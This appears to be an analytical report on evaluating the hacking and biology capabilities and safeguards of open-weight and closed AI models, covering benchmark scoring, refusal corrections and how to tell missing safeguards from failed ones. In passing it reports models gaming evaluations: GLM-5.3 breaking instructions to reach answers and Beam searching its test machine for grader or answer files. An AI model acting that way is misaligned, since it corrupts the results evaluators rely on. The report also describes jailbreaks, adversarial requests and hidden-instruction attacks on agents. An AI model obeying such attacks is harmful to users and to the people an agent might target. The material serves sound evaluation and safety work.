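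The method lets CAISI place models on one scale even when it hasn't run them all on the same tests. CAISI also used it to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's full CTF-Archive score from the challenges the model attempted. In that evaluation, CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and V4 Pro at 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these ratings imply that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

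A single ability number doesn't show how uneven a model's skills are. If ExploitBench milestones are treated like puzzle answers, the same arithmetic puts GLM-5.2 about 280 points behind Mythos Preview, not 190. An average would understate GLM-5.2's weakness at the task that most resembles a real attack.

A model's rating has meaning only in relation to the other models and tasks on the scale, because adding 100 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave every predicted chance of success unchanged. A rating of 800 therefore does not correspond to any particular level of danger. To set a fixed threshold, a regulator would have to specify particular tasks and a success rate on them.

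Tests that are too easy can also hide a difference between two strong models, because both solve nearly every task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives this as one reason some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Scores on the existing tests were close to the maximum, and the gap appeared once researchers had released harder ones.

### Kimi K3 and the full attack

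The two government institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so K3's overall hacking rating is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the others.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, by Shen (2026), gives the average for the top American models as 76.2%. Those figures suggest K3 has a bit less than half the ability of the leaders. The gap is wider at the last milestone, which is running the attacker's own code on the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it on none, so its 32% came entirely from earlier stages.

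The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institutes estimate that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

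Averages and complete attacks should be compared with different baselines. K3's average of step 17, against a baseline of 28.5, makes it look well behind, as in Shen's headline, but a person choosing a target needs the attack to work only once. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a group that made 20 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be much lower or higher than 10%, because ten attempts are too few to estimate it precisely.

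Twenty attempts on a real network might well set off alarms. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for triggering an alert and a path that its builders had deliberately included. The institutes therefore concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack. That conclusion is more useful for judging danger than the description "significantly below" the frontier because it doesn't depend on any other model.

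K3 was a clear advance on GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model, but the size of its lead on ExploitBench is a little uncertain. K3 leads by eight points if GLM-5.2 scored 24%, as the joint assessment reports, and by eleven if it scored 21.4%, as CAISI's own report found two weeks earlier. The gap between those two scores is about three times the standard error that CAISI reported, so the two tests probably differed in some way that neither document explains.

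This baseline goes out of date quickly. In September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to Fasano and colleagues. The security firm Irregular then found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). A developer comparing a new release with GLM-5.2 would have been making a very different claim about marginal risk in September than in June.

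### Measuring the gap in months

Many readers find a gap between models easier to grasp in months than in points. UK AISI tests a model, finds the closed models with about the same score, and counts the months between the release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

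UK AISI estimates from these results that leading open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track during a long task.

Others have measured the lag with different tests. Epoch AI uses an index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, one of Epoch AI's researchers, uses a separate index for hacking.

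| Measured by | Open model | Tests | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
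| DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests DeepSeek selected | About 2 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro appear to conflict mostly because the testers measured different things. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so hacking made up a fifth of its result. V4 Pro was close to the leaders in mathematics but far behind GPT-5.5 on CAISI's private software test (44% against 78%) and on a semi-private reasoning test (46% against 79%). Overall, it was level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

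UK AISI's five-month figure comes from hacking tasks alone, on which V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, so it is the more relevant of the two figures for someone worried about hacking. But on UK AISI's network test, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. Five months is therefore a fair estimate for short tasks but too low for a whole attack.

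DeepSeek's published scores suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. CAISI estimated a longer lag. It had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely. That is a good reason to trust its estimate of V4 Pro's general lag, but not to use that estimate as a measure of hacking ability.

Testers get different answers on whether the lag is larger in hacking or in general ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's two indexes show open models further behind in hacking. These results can both be right, since the models and dates differ, but they show why anyone quoting "the lag" should name the test.

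A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much the leading models improved in that time. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched models from before those jumps. If open developers had been unable to repeat the jumps, a four-month lag in June could have grown much longer.

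UK AISI repeated the comparison after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed UK AISI's hardest network. The lag had "broadly held", at four months counting to K3.1 Pro's launch or five counting to the release of its weights. But anyone could now download a model with abilities that no open model had in the summer. If the leading models improve quickly, open models become more capable even when the lag stays the same, and only a comparison with a fixed threshold would show that increase.

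The comparison also leaves out price. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help with a step that V4 Pro completes occasionally, but not with one it can never do.

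### Comparing models with biologists

A hacking test can end with a working attack, which evaluators can confirm without a human score. Biology tests mostly end with an answer to a question, so test makers have specialists take them to judge how hard the questions are.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. In the Beam report, Reflection used the test's 107 text-only questions and left out 172 that need images. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Experts scored 21.1%. According to Reflection, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 55.5%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro both 52%, and Kimi K3 and K2.6 both 50.5%.

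The all-or-nothing marking may make the gap in scores look wider than the difference in knowledge. If every question has eight statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges 82% of the statements correctly would get about 21% of the questions right, and someone who judges 92% correctly would get about 52%. The models would still outperform the experts, but a lead of 92% to 82% is much less dramatic than a score more than twice as high.

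Expert baselines also differ from test to test. On a general test of molecular biology, a score of 33% is above the median for experts who answered questions in their own fields. On a set of advanced research problems, a score of 14% is above the average for biologists with doctorates. A model's lead over experts on one of these tests therefore can't be compared directly with its lead on another. On the dangerous-pathogen test, all 13 models beat the experts, so the expert baseline no longer helps distinguish between them.

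Such scores don't show that a novice with one of these models could build a weapon, because a high score doesn't guarantee practical competence. The experts who got 21% on the virology questions know the field well enough to do the work, so a high score evidently isn't required for competence either.

The test also leaves out much of what a novice would have to do. Its questions describe the problem clearly and list the possible answers. A novice in a laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which details mattered, describe them to the model and then recognise any bad advice. A model that scores 52% gets nearly half of these questions wrong, and an expert is much more likely than a beginner to spot the wrong answers.

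The test questions don't cover materials, equipment or manual skill, none of which a chatbot can supply. The virology test also leaves out explicitly hazardous content, so it measures related knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Reflection accepts most of these limits and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. A trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who use a search engine would come much closer to answering the question, particularly if the participants did the laboratory work on a harmless stand-in.

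The comparison with experts is relevant because would-be attackers have had to get good advice on failed experiments mainly from specialists, who might have asked what the experiment was for. Several free models now give better answers than those specialists on a written test. This weakens one obstacle, but it doesn't show how much the remaining obstacles still hinder attackers.

### One model against every baseline

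Kimi K3 has results for most of the baselines. The thresholds in the last two rows are invented, because neither Moonshot nor the two institutes set any for K3.

| Baseline | Result for Kimi K3 | How K3 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Best American models, filters off | 32% on ExploitBench against 76%; no full exploits against an average of 20 | Weak |
| American models as the public gets them | K3's safeguards did not prevent the attacks; no scores for the filtered American models on the same tests | Possibly alarming, but unmeasured |
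| Best earlier open model, GLM-5.2 | 32% on ExploitBench against 24%; step 17 of the network attack against step 11 | Strong |
| Human experts | 50.5% on the text-only virology questions against 21.1% | Alarming as a source of advice |
| Novices with a search engine | No such group; Reflection's trial compared K3 users only with Beam users | Unknown |
| Threshold: completes the network attack at least once in ten attempts | Once | Alarming |
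| Threshold: completes it in at least half of ten attempts | Once | Weak |

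## How refusals and test conditions distort capability scores

Comparing Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 with any baseline assumes that both scores measure ability. But many benchmarks mark a refusal as a wrong answer, which makes a well-guarded model look weaker than it is. The tester's choice of settings, tools and computing budget can shift a score even further.

Reflection counted Beam's refusals on only one of its four tests of biological knowledge. On the other three, including the dangerous-pathogen test that Beam narrowly led with 61%, it scored refusals as wrong answers. Each model answered that test's 100 questions three times, so the one-point spread among the top five models is three replies, and a few refusals could have decided their order.

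This probably lowered Beam's score more than those of its closest rivals. On Reflection's separate test of refusals, Beam declined 65% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other 12 models declined 36% or less. If Beam also refused 5% of the pathogen questions, its true score could be as high as 66%. A higher score would matter because Reflection's case for releasing Beam depends on the model not standing out from other open models.

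### Correcting a score for refusals

Reflection counted refusals on one test, World-Class Biology, a set of 96 advanced research questions. Across three runs, totaling 288 replies, Reflection's percentages correspond to 109 correct replies and 14 refusals.

Score with refusals counted as wrong: 109 / 288 = 37.9%

Score on the replies that were not refusals: 109 / 274 = 39.8%

The correction lifts Beam from eighth place to sixth among the 13 models. It assumes that Beam would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. To drop that assumption, let a be the share of all replies that were correct, r the refusal rate, and q the unknown success rate the model would have had on the refused questions:

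score if the model had refused nothing = a + r × q

If q is zero, the original 37.9% is correct. If q equals the success rate on the other questions, the formula gives 39.8%. The result always lies between a and a + r, or between 37.9% and 42.7% for Beam.

Even the top of that range is below Qwen 3.8 Max's 43.4% and Kimi K3's 47.9%, so refusals can't explain why Beam trailed them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 38.2% falls inside the range, so Beam could rank above or below it. With only 96 questions, a score could also shift by about five points depending on which questions happened to be chosen, which is more than the whole correction.

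The correction can be badly wrong when a model refuses the hardest questions. This could plausibly happen on a hazardous-knowledge test, where the most dangerous questions may also need the most specialised knowledge. Suppose a model could solve 90% of 60 easier questions and 20% of 40 hard ones, for a true score of 62%. It refuses 30 of the hard ones and answers the other 70 as well as it can.

| Way of scoring | Calculation | Result |
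|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | (54 + 2) / 100 | 56% |
| Refusals left out | (54 + 2) / 70 | 80% |
| True ability | (54 + 8) / 100 | 62% |
| Range that must contain it | 56% to 56% + 30% | 56–86% |

The uncorrected score of 56% is six points too low, and the corrected score of 80%, which excludes refusals, is 18 points too high. An equally able model without safeguards would score 62% and look much weaker than the one that refused if the corrected score were used. Reflection similarly warns that accuracy without refusals may reflect a different set of questions for each model.

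The range is less precise than a single corrected score, but it can sometimes show whether a benchmark supports a comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused an eighth of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark. If those refusals counted as zero, its range is 64.8 to 77.3, which includes Kimi K3's score of 72.9. GPT-5.6 Sol would have matched Kimi K3 by averaging about 65 on the tasks it refused, so the benchmark doesn't establish which model is better at coding.

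Testers can often narrow the range by repeating questions the model refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's short hacking tasks, and a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Reflection already has three runs of every question. If Beam refused a question once and answered it twice, the two answers are direct evidence about q.

This analysis depends on what counts as a refusal. On World-Class Biology, Reflection counted only explicit statements of unwillingness. On its separate refusal test, it also counted replies that gave general background instead of the requested information. An evasive reply that counted as a refusal on that test could therefore be marked as a wrong answer on World-Class Biology. If Beam gave such replies on World-Class Biology, its true refusal rate was above 4.9% and the range should be wider.

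Attempts that run out of time cause a similar problem. Beam made 30 attempts at a DNA design task: 23 passed, four failed, one was a refusal and two reached the time limit. Reflection left out the two that ran out of time and reported 23 out of 28, or 82.1%. Counting them as failures would give 23 out of 30, or 76.7%. The lower figure seems a fairer measure of how reliably Beam does the task, because Beam had repeatedly called its tools with incorrect arguments in both of the attempts that timed out.

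### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

When a model refuses nearly every task, no correction to its score can show what it is able to do. The nonprofit SaferAI had this problem in 2026 when it compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relied on TechCrunch's account of the test.

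The same article puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. SaferAI's hacking benchmark can't support that claim for Opus 4.7, because the model refused nearly every task and could have scored anywhere from about zero to about 100% without refusals. GPT-5.5's result also depends on its refusal rate, which the article does not give. If SaferAI counted refusals as failures, any refusals would make GPT-5.5 look weaker than it is and GLM-5.2 look closer to it.

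When CAISI ran GPT-5.5 without its filters, it scored far higher than GLM-5.2 on difficult hacking puzzles. Scores also depend on the kind of task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability in a similar range to Opus 4.6's, but GLM-5.2 solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios.

The public could get far more help from GLM-5.2, though, than from Opus 4.7. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made a related point: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." Anyone who claims that two models are level should therefore specify whether they mean what the models can do or what the public can get from them.

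Jailbreaks are a poor way to remove refusals from a capability test. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 with 30 malicious hacking requests. Even the most effective one tended to make the replies less detailed, so a tester who used it to measure ability might well have underestimated the model. With open weights, a tester can instead train the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then check that the model hasn't lost general ability.

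### Why testers tend to under-measure undocumented models

Refusals mostly lower the scores of closed models. Open models from developers that publish little tend to lose points because outsiders don't know how to get the best out of them. UK AISI wrote that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum ability of open models, because it did no elicitation specific to them. It also did not use the developers' own hosting. Whoever hosts a model chooses its numerical precision, its reasoning settings and how much text it can process at once, and a tester who rents access may not know all of these.

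Very small details of a test's setup can lower scores. The Z.ai prompt that made a 5–10% difference to CAISI's mathematics scores was only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Z.ai's advice on hacking or biology tests might make just as much difference, and testers without it can't tell how much lower their scores are as a result.

Reflection's instructions for three of the biology tests used a dollar sign in the placeholder for the answer. Some models copied the sign into their replies, and the marking software treated those answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before marking. A tester who hadn't looked at the replies would have mistaken correct answers for a lack of knowledge.

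Limiting every model's replies to the same length can also penalise models that need longer reasoning. *GLM-5.2-FP8*, Z.ai's model card, gives a maximum of 163,840 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning benchmarks. Reflection allowed every model 65,536 tokens per call and gave no credit to a reply that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. GLM-5.2 still came first on Reflection's virology test, so the limit can't have hurt it much there.

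The software around a model can affect its score more than a model upgrade does. CyberGym is a benchmark of about 1,500 tasks in which a model has to trigger known software flaws. Z.ai had published a score of 68.7% for GLM-5.1 working inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that the same model scored 84.0% in Tencent's own system, where a manager hands out work to several specialised agents, and that switching to the newer GLM-5.2 raised the score only to 84.8%.

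The new system therefore added 15 points, while the new model added less than one. Several agents may also use more computing than one, which could explain part of the gain. Either way, an outsider who treated GLM-5.1's score in a simple set-up as its hacking ability would have considerably underestimated what a skilled team could get from it.

### How the budget changes a comparison

Most agent tests stop a model after a set number of tokens, messages or hours. UK AISI's main comparison of models on short hacking tasks allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. If their scores rose with the bigger budget, the closed models' scores must have risen by about as much.

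On the simulated company network, the token limit did affect the comparison. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A test that stopped early would have shown GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead, because the difference appeared only with the full limit of 100 million tokens.

Readers can't always compare budgets directly, because testers count tokens differently. For its hacking puzzles, CAISI set a limit of one million "weighted" tokens:

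weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads much of its earlier work with every new message, so its total input grows very large. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens and read a million different tokens, for a total input of 18 million including rereading, would have used 990,000 weighted tokens, which is within CAISI's limit. CAISI says its scores on a standard software engineering test tend to be lower than other testers' scores, and that likely reasons are its token budget, its instructions and the software around the model.

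The number of attempts is part of the budget too. On a second DNA task, Beam averaged 27.9% and ranked 11th of the 13 models. Scored by the best of three attempts at each sequence, it reached 51.6% and ranked fifth. The average is the better guide to the danger from someone who gets one try and can't recognise a good result, while the best of three is closer for someone who can try several times and pick out the best result.

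### When a score is too high

More elicitation does not always make a result more accurate, because the test setup can reveal the answers. Tencent's agents at first received feedback from the repaired version of each program, which an attacker looking for an unknown flaw would not have. Tencent replaced that feedback with an internal reviewer, and the 84.0% comes from the corrected test.

A model can also find a shortcut by itself. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular caught the model breaking its instructions. This happened in a different evaluation from the one in which the model completed multi-stage attacks. During Reflection's DNA design task, Beam searched its test computer for files with names suggesting graders or expected answers. Beam found nothing useful, but Reflection knew this only because it had read the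 records of the models' actions.

### How CAISI checked its set-up

CAISI tested the lower-precision version of GLM-5.2 because a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, suggested that Z.ai served that version to its own users. This version stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which roughly halves the memory needed but can reduce accuracy somewhat. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommendations for reasoning, reply length and other settings.

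The two published scores that CAISI reproduced were for tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. A serious mistake in the set-up, or serious damage from the 8-bit form, would probably have lowered CAISI's scores. Developers have a strong incentive to present their models at their best, so matching their figures is a good sign.

But neither test involves using tools over hundreds of messages, so a fault in how GLM-5.2 called its tools could have lowered its hacking scores without affecting its science and mathematics scores. At the time, CAISI had no hacking results from Z.ai to compare with its own. Z.ai later published an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 that was three points above CAISI's. This is consistent with CAISI having slightly underestimated the model, but CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in its own software, so a difference in scoring could also explain the gap.

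### What a report has to state

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, keeps separate figures for what a model knows, how usable its harmful output is and how often it refuses. In its hacking pilot the refusal rate was zero for all three models, so a reader knows that refusals did not lower their scores. To make a capability score readable, a report should state:

- how many tasks the model refused, what counted as a refusal, and the range from a to a + r;
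- which version the tester ran, on whose servers, at what precision and with which filters;
- the instructions, tools and settings, and whether they came from the developer;
- the limits on tokens, messages, time and attempts, and how the tester scored runs that reached them;
- which published results the tester reproduced, and whether anyone checked the records for cheating.

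## Telling a missing safeguard from a failed one

Even when a report lists every test condition, readers may not be able to tell whether GLM-5.2 helped with CAISI's ten step-by-step hacking tasks because a safeguard failed or because none existed. Running several tests that each change one condition can often rule out some explanations.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The developer may have built no safeguard. It may have built one only for other topics, or only for requests that state a harmful purpose. It may rely on a filter on its own servers, which downloaded copies lack. Or it may have built a safeguard for this kind of request, and the safeguard failed.

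| Test | No safeguard built | Built for other topics or plainly malicious wording | Only on the developer's servers | Built for this case and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | Answered, however blatant | Refused if they state a harmful purpose or fall under a covered topic | Refused by the hosted version only | Mostly refused, with lapses |
| Adversarial requests | Answered about as often as direct ones | Answered once the harmful purpose is gone | Depends on the filter; no change in the download | Answered far more often than direct ones |
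| Other domains | No pattern to expect | Large differences between domains | Differences appear only in the hosted version | Other protected domains probably have similar weaknesses |
| Other languages | Little difference | Refusals may weaken outside the main training language | Differences appear only in the hosted version | Refusals may weaken outside the main training language |
| Hosted against downloaded | Same | Same | Hosted version refuses more | Same, if the safeguard is in the model |
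| Successive releases | No change until the developer decides to act | Refusals spread as the developer adds topics | Hosted refusals can change any day, downloaded ones can't | The developer closes the particular gap |

These are tendencies, and a developer can combine safeguards. DeepSeek had both trained R1 to be harmless and put a filter on its servers.

For someone running a downloaded model, only the last column describes a failed safeguard. If a developer trained a model to refuse only openly malicious requests, the safeguard is missing for a request that states no purpose.

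### GLM-5.2 and hacking

Many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses, so CAISI wrote 30 single-message hacking requests that each had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, but a security consultant told Axios that hackers were describing the model as easy to jailbreak.

CAISI ran downloaded weights with no filter, so these refusals came from the model itself. GLM-5.2 therefore has some protection against misuse for hacking that does not depend on Z.ai's servers.

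The ten tasks came from ExploitBench. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its developer's filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. A safeguard that checked each step would have had many chances to intervene in every task, so it is hard to explain how one built for this kind of work could have failed every time.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when nothing in the request is overtly malicious. That is probably right, but the two tests differed in more than wording, since one used single messages and the other used long tasks with tools.

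| | Single message | Long task with tools |
|---|---|---|
| States a malicious purpose | Mostly refused | Not tested |
| States no malicious purpose | Not tested | Never refused |

CAISI could fill the two empty cells using the requests and software it already has, and the results would show what the training responds to. If GLM-5.2 refused long tasks that stated a malicious purpose, the wording of a request would determine whether the model refuses. If it carried them out, Z.ai's training would seem to cover conversation but not tasks that use tools.

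The other gap is Z.ai's servers. The *Errors* page in the company's developer documentation lists the codes its service returns when a request goes wrong. Code 1301 means the system detected "potentially unsafe or sensitive content" in the request or the reply. So Z.ai has a filter, but the page doesn't list the topics it covers, and "sensitive" could mean politically sensitive. A tester could send Z.ai's service the same ten tasks and count the 1301 errors.

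CAISI's tests of agent security add a clue about Z.ai's priorities. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than the other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software adapted to it, though not as long as the American closed models. Z.ai may therefore have worked to protect customers who use GLM-5.2 as an agent, but not the people such an agent might attack. The resistance could also be a side effect of training the model to follow its user's instructions closely.

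Two explanations remain plausible for the results on the ten tasks. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse only openly malicious hacking requests, or requests in ordinary conversation, and put no safeguard on exploit development in either the model or its servers. Or it may rely on the filter on its servers to cover exploit development. In both cases, the downloaded model has no safeguard against exploit development. It is possible, but much less likely, that Z.ai trained such a safeguard into the weights and it failed on all ten tasks.

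DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clear contrast. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that, on DeepSeek's own service, the model refused every direct harmful request but complied with 98–100% of adversarial ones. This is the pattern in the table's last column. DeepSeek, or someone whose work it used, had built a safeguard that recognised the direct requests, but the safeguard failed under attack.

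### GLM-5.2 and biology

The biology results are harder to diagnose. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive questions more often than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. This middling rate could come from weak training to refuse biology questions, or from general training that makes the model refuse questions containing alarming words, including some about biology.

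*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5, in a way that helps tell a missing safeguard from a failed one. It used 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within a set, the task stays the same, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a more dangerous organism and then to one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. All three versions read like legitimate research. Another 15 control requests used the same database records as the most hazardous versions, but with an explicitly harmful goal and no medical or defensive purpose. Each model received every request five times.

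| Model | Openly harmful controls refused | Hazardous target, research wording | Harmless target, research wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| GLM-5 | 73.3% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

GLM-5 refused about three quarters of the requests that announced a harmful goal, but less than a tenth of those that mentioned equally hazardous targets in research language. This matches the table of explanations for a safeguard that responds to malicious wording. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same pattern, so the pattern isn't limited to Chinese developers. DeepSeek V3.2, by contrast, appears to have no safeguard for this subject.

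GLM-5 also answered about a quarter of the openly harmful controls. A safeguard aimed at malicious wording should have stopped those, so Z.ai's safeguard in biology seems to be narrow and unreliable. This is only indirect evidence about GLM-5.2, which is a later model. Weidener and colleagues also used public services, whose filters may have produced some of the refusals.

Whether GLM-5 counts as well calibrated depends on which column the reader uses. One common measure, Youden's J, subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on hazardous ones:

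J on openly harmful requests = 73.3% − 0.4% = 72.9 points

J on hazardous research requests = 8.9% − 0.4% = 8.5 points

The paper mainly uses the research requests, on which GLM-5 scores poorly. The online results table, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the openly harmful ones and ranks GLM-5 fifth of 22 models. The online ranking is the better guide to how GLM-5 handles a person who types out a plan to hurt people, but it is little help with an attacker who knows not to mention the plan.

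### BioTIER

SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of biology, with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Of these, 249 concern the narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and SecureBio thinks models should refuse them for almost everyone. Another 149 concern research that verified scientists may need but the general public doesn't. The other 144 are harmless questions that a model should answer, including some that sound similar to the dangerous ones.

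Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. If a company's service reported that it had blocked a request, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three grading models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A full answer with a warning attached counted as an answer, and vague background information counted as a refusal. All three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

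Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of the first two groups, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Among the open-weight models, the two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss refused the most, at 47.1% and 37.1%, followed by GLM-5.2 at 33.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 both refused less than 30%. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.2 between the American models and the other Chinese ones.

BioTIER doesn't show how each safeguard works. It includes no jailbreaks, long conversations or languages other than English, which leaves several rows of the diagnostic table empty. It also doesn't score answers for accuracy. In SaferAI's test, as reported by *The Next Web*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which shows how much the refusal rate depends on the tasks.

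Kimi K2.6 is a more extreme example. It refused under 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts but about 95% of all RefusalBench requests, including nearly all the harmless ones. The two tests used different requests, and the companies serving the model or their filters may also have differed. Either result alone would mislead a reader about K2.6, and even with both, it's unclear which refusals Moonshot trained into the weights.

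BioTIER also found a gap that nearly all developers share. On one hazardous theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name, most of the 52 models answered all 12 questions. Even the four models with the best overall results answered between six and ten. Since ten companies have the same gap, it seems more likely that they left the topic out than that each company's safeguard failed independently. If so, Anthropic had no safeguards for this theme, though its safeguards worked well for almost all the topics around it.

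The date of a test also matters. Marshall and colleagues tested four closed models in May 2026 and again on July 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same. None of Gemini's refusals in May came from blocks by Google's service, but almost all of them did by July. Google had evidently changed the safeguards around the model, so a tester who compared a May result for one release with a July result for the next could mistake a new filter for better training.

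### Separating the provider's blocks from the model's refusals

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) built the test in *BioSecBench-Refusal* around this distinction. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks for agents that read data files and use software. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, many of which contain words that might trigger a filter. They invented the other 46, which look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, often in an attached file, so an agent has to analyse the data to notice it.

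The researchers ran ten American closed models in 16 combinations of model and agent software, three times per task. Each company's service leaves a recognisable mark in the record when it blocks a request, such as a fixed message or a special stop code. The researchers first picked out those blocks automatically, then used a separate model to check the remaining records for cases where the agent itself had declined.

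Most refusals came from the companies' filters. With GPT-5.5, which is typical, OpenAI's service blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4% after it had started to reason. The blocked tasks never reached the model, so without the filter it could have refused anywhere from 4% to 44% of the routine tasks.

When a model's weights are open, a tester can avoid this problem by running the same tasks with and without the developer's filter, as Agarwal tried to do with Kimi K3. Wintermute and colleagues included no open-weight models, so they could not make this comparison.

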